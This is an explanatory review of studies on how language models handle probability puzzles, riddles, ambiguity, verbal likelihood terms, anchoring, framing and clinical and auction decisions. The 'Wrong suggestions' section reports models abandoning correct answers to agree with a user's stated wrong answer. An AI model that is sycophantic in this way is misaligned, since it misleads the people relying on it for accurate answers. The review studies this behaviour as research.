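Avena and colleagues tested no people, so their results can't show whether the models did better or worse than people would on these problems. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on riddles instead of probability problems. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation.

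Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered all the riddles ten times. One hundred people each answered six.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none. To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence of recall, because a riddle that was simply easier should have been easier in both versions.

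The comparison was uneven in that people had as long as they wanted, while the models ran without their extended reasoning modes and gave an answer with a one-sentence explanation. The question "How is this possible?" also suggests a trick, although people read the same words and mostly weren't misled.

### Wrong suggestions

Models may also rely on an answer supplied in the prompt. Avena and colleagues tested this by adding a note to the counterintuitive problems that began "My take" and gave a wrong answer. Changing an answer to agree with the user is known as sycophancy. They measured the loss relative to each model's earlier accuracy:

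loss = 1 − (accuracy with the suggestion ÷ accuracy without it)

| What the note contained | Average loss | Effect on a score of 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer that people tend to give | 11% | 0.53 |
| The same answer with a faulty argument written by the researchers | 7% | 0.55 |
| A wrong answer and explanation that another model had produced | 34% | 0.39 |

Every configuration lost accuracy, and written-out reasoning gave no clear protection. Avena and colleagues suggest that models find other models' mistakes persuasive because they are written like correct solutions. This is plausible, but the third note changed the suggested answer as well as the style of the argument. The researchers took each problem's wrong answer from the best-performing model that had failed it, so these were errors that even good models make, and other models may have been close to making them anyway. Giving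 the same wrong answers without the explanations would show how much the writing matters. The faulty human arguments lowered accuracy no more than a bare answer did, and may have lowered it less because they gave the models something to refute.

Considering someone else's opinion can be rational if you are unsure and they may know more. It is harder to defend here, because a model can check the answer by calculating it. Models seem to be swayed most easily when they are unsure. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), with reasoning switched on, 56% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers became wrong answers that matched the user's stated belief.

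Other studies found losses of a similar order. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), pressure towards a false answer reduced the average accuracy of six older models from 60.4% to 54.2%, a relative loss of about 10%. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading passage, rather than a user's opinion, to questions from a graduate economics exam, and average accuracy across 38 models fell from 62.2% to 49.1%.

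### Models of late 2026

The models that Avena and colleagues tested have since been replaced by models that are much better at mathematics. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model it released in September 2026 scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and helped to solve long-standing open problems. There seems to be no published rerun of the 20 problems on models of this generation, so 0.59 is best treated as a result for early 2026. But mathematical skill alone doesn't guarantee a higher score, because the earlier models were already almost perfect on the textbook exercises and the golden-sheep problem needs only fractions.

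The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of 544 easy questions, more than half of which involve images. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly. Across all 18 models tested, about 8% of the wrong answers came from solving a well-known version of the question or accepting a false premise, though this figure is approximate because another AI model sorted the errors. These mistakes make up less than 1% of all answers, but few of the questions are altered versions of famous puzzles, so the rate on such puzzles could be much higher. The researchers planned a category for probabilistic reasoning, but none of its questions passed their quality checks.

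Simply rerunning the 20 problems would no longer settle the matter. They have been online with full solutions since June 2026, so a newer model may have learned the answer to the golden-sheep problem the way earlier models learned Monty Hall's.

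## Judging when the odds are not given

Unlike the puzzles in the previous section, many everyday judgements do not come with the information needed to work out an answer. Researchers have tested models on four kinds of qualitative uncertainty: bets with unknown odds, descriptions of people and situations, words such as "unlikely", and games where the player must learn the odds from results.

### Ellsberg's urn

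An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You draw one ball and win $100 if its colour matches your bet. Would you rather bet on red or on black? Would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

Ellsberg published this problem along with the two-urn version. People usually choose red and then "black or yellow", the bets with known odds (1/3 and 2/3). Ellsberg's evidence came from thought experiments, but *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) points to a large body of later experiments that found the same pattern, along with wide differences between individuals.

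No set of probabilities fits both answers. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring red to black means that

r > b

Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that

b + y > r + y

Subtracting y from both sides gives b > r, which contradicts the first answer. A dislike of risk can't explain the two answers, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, and someone who maximises expected utility always picks the bet with the better chance of winning.

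Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both questions in their study of 18 biases. GPT-4 repeated the human pattern. The chi-squared statistic, which here measures how far its answers shifted between the two questions, was 39.5 out of a possible 60. GPT-3.5 showed no clear pattern. Its answers often failed to account for the fixed total of black and yellow balls, and many were illogical.

GPT-4 also avoided unknown odds in a story about new industry standards, but it favoured them in a story about a fruit importer. In that story, exactly one of three fruits will become popular, and the chance is 1/3 for mangosteen and 2/3 for durian and rambutan combined. GPT-4 leaned towards durian over mangosteen, and then towards "mangosteen and rambutan" over "durian and rambutan". A general liking for durian would not explain the second choice, but a misreading could explain both. If GPT-4 gave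 durian and rambutan a 2/3 chance each, durian would look more likely than mangosteen, and mangosteen and rambutan together would look certain to include the winner.

In the more recent *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance and one with an unknown mix. It showed near-complete ambiguity aversion. When the odds were stated, it chose almost exactly by average payoff. Tak and colleagues list its ambiguity aversion among its departures from human behaviour, so the model exaggerates a human tendency on this test.

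As with the two urns, a model that is indifferent between the bets might also pick the known one every time. A tester could check for this by slightly raising the payoff of the unknown bet, because an indifferent model would then switch to it.

### Is avoiding unknown odds a mistake?

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that permits the usual answers. Under their maxmin rule, a chooser who can't settle on one set of probabilities considers every set that seems possible, finds each option's lowest expected utility, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. In Ellsberg's urn this means comparing the worst possible chances of winning:

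| Bet | Chance if none of the 60 are black | Chance if all 60 are black | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The rule picks red and then "black or yellow", as most people do. This is appealing if the person who filled the urn might want you to lose. More generally, you might think it wrong to invent a precise probability without evidence for one.

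But the rule can cost you money. Suppose you bet on "black or yellow", and someone who has seen the ball tells you that it isn't yellow. Your bet is now effectively on black. If you still consider every mix possible, the worst-case chance is 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so under the rule you should pay, say, $1 to switch to red. But you could have bet on "red or yellow" at the start and had the same chance of winning without paying the $1. A defender of the rule can reply that a sensible person would foresee this and stick to the original bet, but that means ignoring the rule after learning that the ball isn't yellow.

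So whether GPT-4 made an error with the coloured balls depends on the standard used to judge it. Its answers about fruit are harder to defend. The worst case is 1/3 for mangosteen and 0 for durian, so the maxmin rule gives the opposite answers. The two answers are also inconsistent with each other under expected utility theory.

### Linda and the conjunction rule

In the Linda problem, the uncertainty comes from a description. The conjunction fallacy breaks the conjunction rule, which states that

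P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because P(A) also includes the cases in which A is true and B is not.

In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, participants ranked eight statements about Linda by likelihood. About 85% put "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" and below "active feminist". The usual explanation is representativeness, or judging how likely something is by how well it matches the description. People may instead take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. Psychologists have tried to rule this out by rewording the question, and the fallacy persists.

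Chen and colleagues gave both GPT models the same eight statements to rank, and both usually repeated the human error. The researchers also wrote two business versions. In one, a factory is known for sustainable production, and the unlikely-sounding statement is that it specialises in acid-washed denim. The combined statement adds that the factory uses only organic cotton and other eco-friendly materials.

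The statistical test behind these results is too lenient. Chen and colleagues checked whether the models committed the fallacy more often than random rankings would, and put the random rate at one in three. The correct rate is two in three, because they count a ranking as correct only if the combined statement comes below both of its parts, which happens in a third of random orders. Under their test, 21 fallacies in 30 answers would count as overwhelming evidence (p < 0.0001), but random rankings would contain 20 on average. A better measure would be how often the combined statement ranks above the unlikely part, which happens half the time by chance.

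The format also matters. GPT-4 mostly solved the two-statement version that Bini and colleagues used, where the model has to compare the combination directly with one of its parts. When ranking eight statements, it can place each one by how well it fits Linda without making that comparison. People tend to fail both versions.

### Forecasts for an election

Election forecasts, as well as famous puzzles, can test whether a model's probabilities fit together. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used judgements that Huang and colleagues had collected from Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant gave 78 probabilities for events such as Trump winning Ohio, Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, and either Trump winning Nevada or Biden winning Georgia. In November 2025, Imannezhad and colleagues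 put the same questions to GPT-5, once for each of 553 participants. They told it to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state, and as if the result were still unknown.

Suppose someone gives Trump a 60% chance in Ohio and 30% in Michigan. Three rules then constrain the other answers:

- Trump can't have more than a 30% chance of winning both. A higher answer is a conjunction error. It is single if it exceeds only one of the two figures (say, 40%) and double if it exceeds both (say, 70%).
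- Trump must have at least a 60% chance of winning one or the other. A lower answer is a disjunction error. An answer of 50% is a single error, because it is below only one of the two figures, and 20% is a double error.
- An event and its opposite must have probabilities that sum to 100%. With only two candidates in contention, Biden must have a 40% chance in Ohio.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
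| Answers with a conjunction error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Answers with a disjunction error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those errors that were double | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average gap from 100% for the two candidates in one state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average gap from 100% for the four possible results in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |

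GPT-5 avoided most of the human errors, and nearly all the errors it did make were single ones. The probabilities people gave for the four possible results must often have added up to far more than 100%, because a total can't be more than 100 points too low. Someone who was unsure about all four and answered 50% for each would reach 200%.

GPT-5 favoured Trump by 84 percentage points in Montana and Biden by 39 in Michigan, so its consistent answers did not come from treating every state as a toss-up. It also favoured Trump by 10 points in Georgia, which Biden won, so it does not seem to have simply recalled the result. When Imannezhad and colleagues asked about the 2028 election without naming candidates, the error rates were even lower, at 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions.

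Seeing its earlier answers probably helped the model. Imannezhad and colleagues let GPT-5 see its seven most recent questions and answers, to imitate human working memory. The six questions about single states came first, so they all fit within that limit. When GPT-5 gave Biden's chance in Ohio after Trump's, it only had to subtract Trump's from 100. But people also answered those six questions in one block, and their totals still missed 100% by 25 points on average.

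This limited memory might also explain some of GPT-5's remaining errors. When it answered most of the combined questions, it no longer had access to its single-state answers. GPT-5 gave Trump about a 92% chance in Montana, so his chance of winning both Montana and Georgia should be only slightly lower than his chance of winning Georgia alone. If GPT-5's estimate for Georgia shifted by a few points in the meantime, the combined answer could easily be too high.

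Simulated participants who made more conjunction errors also made more disjunction errors, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that one mechanism produces both kinds of error, and they compare this mechanism to early models of human judgement that use the mathematics of quantum theory. They add that the correlation may be a side effect of the low error rates.

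Consistency could also produce the correlation. "Trump wins Ohio or Michigan" is the opposite of "Biden wins both". If GPT-5's answers to opposite questions like these sum to 100%, then whenever it puts "Biden wins both" above "Biden wins Ohio", it also puts "Trump wins Ohio or Michigan" below "Trump wins Ohio". Every conjunction error would then have a matching disjunction error, which would explain why the two rates are almost the same.

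### What "unlikely" means as a number

For words such as "unlikely", people's usual answer is itself the standard, so a model that differs from it is the one in error.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, ranging from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn eleven expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times per expression. The researchers compared the answers with averages that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost identical numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

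For most other expressions, models gave higher numbers than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The human average combines people who take "possible" to mean a chance close to zero with others who take it to mean a chance close to 50%. The prompt may also have drawn models towards the middle by describing 50 as "a coin flip".

Petridis and colleagues also added up the averages for pairs of opposites:

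| Pair | People's total | Models' total |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 98 | 99.9 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| Improbable and probable | 84 | 91.3 |
| Unlikely and likely | 85 | 95.7 |

The models place opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" at more nearly equal distances from 50% than people do. This doesn't make the models more rational, because probability theory requires the chances of rain and no rain to sum to 100% but doesn't require the two words to be equally far from 50%.

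If a model says that a delay is "unlikely" and means 20%, a reader who takes the word to mean 15% will underestimate the risk. The paper's abstract emphasises this bias for negative words, but the evidence that it affects them more than positive words is weak. The gap was larger for negative words by an average of 2.1 points (median 0.9), and this difference was not statistically significant when the researchers asked the models to explain their answers.

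This example also assumes that a model uses words the same way when writing as when reading. To check, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate call what number that word represented. On average, GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only ten evenly spaced values will miss by 2.5 points on average. But Mistral 7B missed by 27 points and Llama 3 8B by 28, which is worse than the 25-point average error from answering 50 every time. The researchers did not give people this test.

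Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers less variable, but it also caused some strange errors. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%. Its explanation showed that it had estimated how likely someone was to type the exact text of the prompt.

Models can also pick words to describe data. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 lists of measurements and asked it to describe the chance that the next one would fall in a given range. In one example, GPT-4 saw the heights of 20 specimens and had to say whether the next was "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" below 99. Twelve of the 20 were below 99, which suggests a chance of about 60%. GPT-4 did better than random guessing on all four measures of consistency but was far from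 perfect. It sometimes chose the same word even when the odds in the question changed.

The journal *npj Complexity* has since published the study, according to *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI* (Kejriwal, 2026). In the 2024 version, GPT-4's median for "likely" differed by 15 points from the median of 123 people surveyed online, although the two matched on "almost certain" and "about even". Changing the prompt language produced the largest differences: GPT-4's number for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese, and GPT-3.5's by 65. Translation may partly explain this, because a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

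Belém and colleagues found that models give the same uncertainty word a higher number when it accompanies a statement they rate as true. The task is to report how confident the speaker sounds, so the model's own view of the statement should not affect the number. People make the same error, but much less.

### Learning the odds from results

Sometimes the only way to learn the odds is to try the options. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people, mostly students in Xi'an, on three psychological tests. Each person took one test. The models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and two of them, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models.

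The first was the Iowa Gambling Task, which Li and colleagues rewrote as a game about treasure chests. In each of 80 rounds, the player opens one of four chests. Two give large rewards but even larger penalties in the long run. The other two give smaller rewards but pay better overall. These two good chests pay the same on average, but one has frequent small penalties and the other has less frequent ones. The table shows the share of choices in the last ten rounds, in rounded percentages:

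| | Bad chests | Good chest, frequent penalties | Good chest, rarer penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 32 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 27 | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 9 | 88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 40 | 57 |
| o4-mini | 4 | 80 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 58 | 39 |

All five models scored better than people over the whole game, and four had almost stopped opening the bad chests by the end. GPT-4o was closer to people than to the other models. The models' strong preferences between the good chests differ from people's choices but are not irrational, because those chests pay the same on average. Li and colleagues think the models are more sensitive than people to how often penalties occur. If so, the direction of the effect varies between models, since o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the chest with frequent penalties.

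The score comparison was uneven because every prompt gave the model a complete written record of its earlier choices and results. People saw the result of each round and their running total, and had to remember the rest. A model's internal settings don't change during the game, so it can learn only from this record. People given the same record might also have stopped opening the bad chests sooner.

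In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player matches items by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. The rule changes without warning after eight correct matches in a row. Four of the five models beat people, and DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as people. Those four models mostly made perseverative errors, meaning they kept using the old rule after it had changed. People made more of the other kinds of error.

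Even a perfect player would make much the same mix of errors, so the models' errors may reflect good play rather than rigidity. A player can't notice that the rule has changed until the old one fails. Two rules are then left to try, and the first one tried is wrong half the time. If each card matches on only one feature, a perfect player makes one perseverative error and an average of half an error of another kind per rule change.

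In the remaining test, the Cambridge Gambling Task, players know the odds. A coin is under one of ten boxes, each red or blue, and the player picks a colour and stakes between 5% and 95% of their points. The models almost always picked the more common colour, which people often failed to do, especially when the split was six to four.

The models also changed their stakes less than people did as the odds improved, and it is less clear who was right. The largest stake gives the highest average score, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% whatever the odds. But anyone who stakes 95% on a 60% chance will lose nearly everything four times in ten. For a player whose utility is the logarithm of their points, the best share to stake is

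2p − 1

where p is the chance of winning. That is 20% when p is 0.6 and 80% when p is 0.9. People staked around 25% at the weakest odds and raised their stakes as the odds improved, which is much closer to this formula than a constant 90%.

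## Anchoring, framing and the reading of evidence in professional decisions

Managers, doctors and researchers often have to decide without a formula that gives the right answer. In a paired test of such a decision, a language model's answers may shift in the same direction as people's, possibly by more, or in the opposite direction. Showing that a model shifts more than people do requires comparable human data, which most of the large studies lack.

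### A pair for anchoring and a pair for framing

The marketing-budget question from Malberg and colleagues, which mentions 87%, tests for anchoring. A framing test describes the same facts in different words. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, asked models about lung cancer surgery, using survival figures in one version and mortality figures in the other. If 90% of patients survive an operation, 10% die, so the recommendation should be the same.

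Framing is a cleaner test of bias than anchoring, because the two descriptions in a framing test are logically equivalent, while an anchor can be taken as a hint about the answer. The choice of frame can also carry a hint, though. For example, a colleague who quotes the death rate instead of the survival rate may be trying to warn you.

The direction of an anchoring effect also varies. *A Warning for AI Biases at Work* covers 40,000 trials with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On its anchoring question, about how often the stock market had gone up, GPT-4's answers shifted in the opposite direction to people's. The later GPT-4o's answers to the budget questions shifted strongly in the same direction as people's. Both the model and the question changed, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

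### Thirty biases in managers' decisions

Malberg and colleagues ranked 188 biases by how often management publications mentioned them, then chose the top 30, with a few replacements. Their 200 scenarios cover eight managers in each of 25 industry groups. In one, a clinical operations manager at a drug company has seen the Phase 2 results and must decide whether to go ahead with Phase 3 trials. The researchers checked 300 of the 30,000 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could matter.

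In its general form, their score compares how far the two answers are from a reference option:

score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) ÷ max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the altered one, y₁ and y₂ are the reference options, and k is +1 or −1, again chosen so that a positive score means a human-like shift. Suppose the reference is 90%, close to the anchor, and the model's answer moves from 30% to 60%. The two answers are six and three steps from the reference, so with k = 1 the score is 0.5.

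The table shows the five strongest human-like biases and the two clear reversals, averaged over 20 models from the period up to late 2024.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bias | Seek information that can't affect the decision | 0.54 | 0.29 to 0.70 |
| In-group bias | Favour members of their own group | 0.41 | 0.00 to 0.85 |
| Survivorship bias | Judge from the successes and overlook the failures | 0.41 | −0.01 to 0.82 |
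| Framing | Respond to the wording | 0.41 | 0.10 to 0.55 |
| Anchoring | Move towards an irrelevant number | 0.39 | −0.05 to 0.67 |
| Status quo bias | Prefer to leave things as they are | −0.42 | −0.69 to 0.24 |
| Disposition effect | Sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost | −0.69 | −0.95 to −0.10 |

Of the 30 average scores, 24 were positive, meaning human-like, although many were close to zero. All 20 models reversed the disposition effect, and the average reversal was larger than any of the human-like averages. Eighteen models also reversed status quo bias. Malberg and colleagues attribute the negative scores on both tests to a preference for change, which is no more rational than a preference for keeping things as they are. Some 2026 reasoning models also show reversed biases.

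Malberg and colleagues compared the models with a program that chose options at random, not with people. Their scores therefore show whether a model's answers shifted in the human-like direction or the reverse, but we can't tell from GPT-4o's anchoring score of 0.60 whether managers' answers would have shifted less.

There was no clear link between a model's bias and its size or general ability. However, this comparison used the average strength of the shifts, regardless of their direction. The random program scored zero when shifts in opposite directions could cancel out, but 0.54 when they could not. The real models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. The measure therefore counts any inconsistency between the two answers as bias, and a model can get a low bias score by answering consistently. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that failed to choose an option in a third of the tests, had the lowest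 score.

### Eight biases in 45 models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote 220 scenario templates with psychologists, filled the gaps with different jobs, objects and numbers, and then wrote each question at five levels of detail.

This survey has no control questions. A program searched each reply for the answer options, used nearby words to determine whether the model was endorsing or rejecting them, and classed the answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated. The score is the share of answers that were not biased, so irrelevant replies raise it. The table instead shows the share that were biased, averaged over all models. The examples are those Knipper and colleagues use to define each bias.

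| Bias | Example of a biased answer | Least detail | Most detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Deciding from their clothes which of two people is the therapist and which the electrician | 56% | 52% |
| Framing | Choosing a surgeon with an 83% success rate over one with an 11% mortality rate | 53% | 45% |
| Prospect theory | Taking 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average | 46% | 37% |
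| Interpretation | Assuming that strangers' laughter is a good or bad sign | 45% | 36% |
| Anchoring | Putting Florida's population in the hundreds of thousands after reading about 130,000 travellers | 39% | 36% |
| Overattribution | Rejecting a qualified candidate who seems irritable | 33% | 46% |
| Availability | Driving instead of flying because of a friend's emergency landing | 28% | 13% |
| Confirmation | Asking for flu medicine when the doctor suspects another illness | 13% | 11% |

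Representativeness comes out as the strongest bias, but the example suggests that some of the "biased" answers were sensible. Knipper and colleagues treat the two people as equally likely to be the therapist whatever they are wearing. Suppose that 40% of electricians and 2% of therapists wear overalls to work, and everyone else dresses formally. If one person is in overalls and the other is dressed formally, the odds that the formally dressed one is the therapist are

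(0.98 × 0.40) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60) ≈ 33

The probability is about 97%. By Bayes' rule, ignoring the clothes would be the mistake. The prospect theory example has a similar problem, because it counts ordinary caution as a bias.

The surgeon example, on the other hand, has a correct answer, because an 11% mortality rate is an 89% success rate, which is better than 83%. Random choices would be wrong half the time, so the average of about 50% is hard to interpret, but individual models differ widely. Gemma 2 9B gave the biased answer to 84% of framing questions and o4-mini to 6%. If the test questions resemble the example, a model can get them right by converting both figures to the same form. It can't do this when the survival and mortality versions appear in separate conversations, so a model that does well here could still fail the lung cancer surgery test.

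More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases. For availability, the share of biased answers fell by 15 percentage points between the shortest prompts and the fourth level. However, the levels differ in more than the amount of detail. The second restates the task clearly, the third and fourth list steps and ask for qualities such as objectivity, and the fifth adds true background information. Overattribution rose from 33% to 48% at the third level, and Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra text drew attention to the candidate's behaviour. The paper's abstract gives the increase as up to 8.8%, which doesn't match the paper's averages for each level.

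The paper's 39.5% figure for the effect of size is also confusing. The abstract gives it as the share of cases in which models with over 32 billion parameters (internal settings) can reduce bias, while the conclusion gives it as the largest reduction. The scores for one family, Qwen 2.5, are clearer. Biased answers fell from 57% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 39% at 7 billion and 31% at both 32 and 72 billion. On the representativeness questions, however, the two largest Qwen models gave "biased" answers slightly more often than the smallest, as you would expect if the clothes are real evidence.

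The two surveys differ on the effect of model size largely because they measure different things. A larger model has an advantage when one option is better and the model can find it through arithmetic or general knowledge, as with the surgeons or the safety of flying. In most of the budget questions and other management decisions, no option is correct, and a prompt with only one version of the question doesn't show which detail the tester changed.

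### Clinical advice

Wang and Redelmeier come closest to comparing models with professionals. They wrote ten short clinical cases, each designed to reveal one bias and each in two versions. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both since replaced, answered in the role of 500 imaginary clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, gives these figures for GPT-4:

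| Test | Answer counted | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Recommends lung cancer surgery | 75% with survival figures | 12% with mortality figures |
| Order of information | Lists a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis | 100% when coughing up blood comes first | 26% when a history of lung disease comes first |
| Hindsight | Calls a past treatment inappropriate | 85% after a bad outcome | 0% after a good one |
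| Base rates | Gives the right probability of disease | 94% when the disease is common | 93% when it is rare |

GPT-4 showed a bias in nine of the ten cases. The exception was base-rate neglect, where the question supplies the numbers and doctors do badly. Some of the shift in the second row may reflect medical convention, since case notes usually begin with the reason for the visit. The framing and hindsight results are harder to defend. A bad outcome might be weak evidence that a treatment was a poor choice, but it can't justify a swing from 0% to 85%.

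GPT-4's framing gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 in earlier research on doctors, so by this measure it showed a larger version of the human bias. The 34-point gap matches a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, in which 84% of doctors preferred surgery to radiation when they saw survival figures and 50% did when they saw mortality figures.

A larger gap in percentages doesn't have to mean a stronger pull on each answer, though. Suppose that every respondent has some leaning for or against surgery, that these leanings follow a bell curve, and that the mortality frame moves the whole curve. The size of the move, in standard deviations, is

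- doctors: Φ⁻¹(0.84) − Φ⁻¹(0.50) ≈ 0.99
- GPT-4: Φ⁻¹(0.75) − Φ⁻¹(0.12) ≈ 1.85

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the curve. If GPT-4's leanings vary about half as much as doctors' do, the same move would produce both results. Doctors differ in training and temperament, so a frame tips only those who were close to undecided. The imaginary clinicians were all the same model, and their assigned characteristics made no significant difference to the size of the bias. For a hospital relying on the model, the 63 points still matter, because its advice really would change that often.

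Gemini, by contrast, showed no framing effect on the surgery question, and several of its other biases were the opposite of human ones. In a case about giving in to pressure, for example, it was less likely to order a test when someone had asked for it. A hospital that corrected Gemini's advice for GPT-4's biases would have made that advice worse in such cases.

Other medical studies add misleading text to exam questions and measure the loss of accuracy. In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, from 2024, GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by an average of 5.1% with the added text, compared with 20.1% for Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 lost only 0.2% when the text was meant to trigger confirmation bias, but 14.0% when it was meant to trigger false consensus, or overestimating how many people share a view. In August 2026, RSNA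 News' *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* described a similar study of radiology questions. Lost accuracy is a practical measure, but it doesn't alone show whether a model made the mistake people make or a different one.

### Less variable than people

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), a paper from the University of Lausanne and Nanyang Technological University, provides evidence that models vary less than people. In its auction experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played a seller over 60 rounds. The seller sets a reserve price, the lowest acceptable price, from 0 to 100. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is greater. If no bid reaches the reserve, the seller gets nothing. Each model played 40 sellers with the age, gender and field of study of real participants in an earlier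 experiment.

The standard deviation of reserve prices was 23 for people and between 8 and 12 for the models. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment, a model's results were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99. Changing the temperature made little difference. Showing the models 30 rounds of a person's choices and asking them to continue in the same way made their prices more varied, but still less varied than people's.

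People also raised their reserve prices as the number of bidders increased, which theory says is a mistake. Let F(r) be the probability that a bidder values the item at less than r, and f(r) the density of bidders at r. Raising the reserve price by a tiny amount d matters only when exactly one of the n bidders is at or above it. With probability n × F(r)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − F(r)), that bidder pays d more. With probability n × F(r)ⁿ⁻¹ × f(r) × d, the bidder drops out and the seller loses r. At the best price the expected gain and loss are equal, and everything involving n cancels:

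r = (1 − F(r)) ÷ f(r)

Feng and colleagues describe two distributions of bidders' values. The reported profits fit the one with mostly low values, where F(r) = (r ÷ 100)^(1/3). For that distribution, the best reserve price is about 42, whether there is one bidder or ten.

The models partly repeated the human error. With one bidder, GPT-4o set an average price of about 2 and the two Claude models about 15. All three models set higher prices with four bidders, but their prices then levelled off between 20 and 26, while people kept raising theirs to nearly 40 with ten bidders.

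Feng and colleagues describe the models as converging on rational, profit-maximising behaviour, which seems too generous for the auction. A lone bidder pays exactly the reserve price, so GPT-4o's reserve price of 2 brings in about 1.5 on average, compared with 10.5 for the best price. Over all rounds, a seller with no reserve price could expect about 33 per round, and one who always chose 42 about 38. The models averaged 33.0 to 34.5, slightly more than people, who averaged 32.8. Their prices were steady but well below the best one. The models came closer to the optimum in a second task, ordering stock.

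Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of the study for businesses, warns that models react sharply to small changes in a situation, often more than people do. An experiment on how models read statistical evidence shows such a reaction, but the auction results do not. Increasing the number of bidders from four to ten changed people's prices much more than the models'.

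### Either side of 0.05

Suppose 52% of patients recover on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drugs were equally effective. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05.

Nothing special happens to the evidence at that point. With these recovery rates, the difference between p = 0.049 and p = 0.051 is the difference between a trial with about 302 patients in each group and one with about 297. If you had no reason to favour either drug beforehand, the probability that Drug A is better is approximately

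1 − p ÷ 2

That gives 97.55% in the larger trial and 97.45% in the smaller one. Two studies can have quite different p-values and still be compatible. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) gives the example of a study with p = 0.005 and a repeat with p = 0.19. If the two are equally precise, chance alone would make their results differ by at least this much about 29% of the time.

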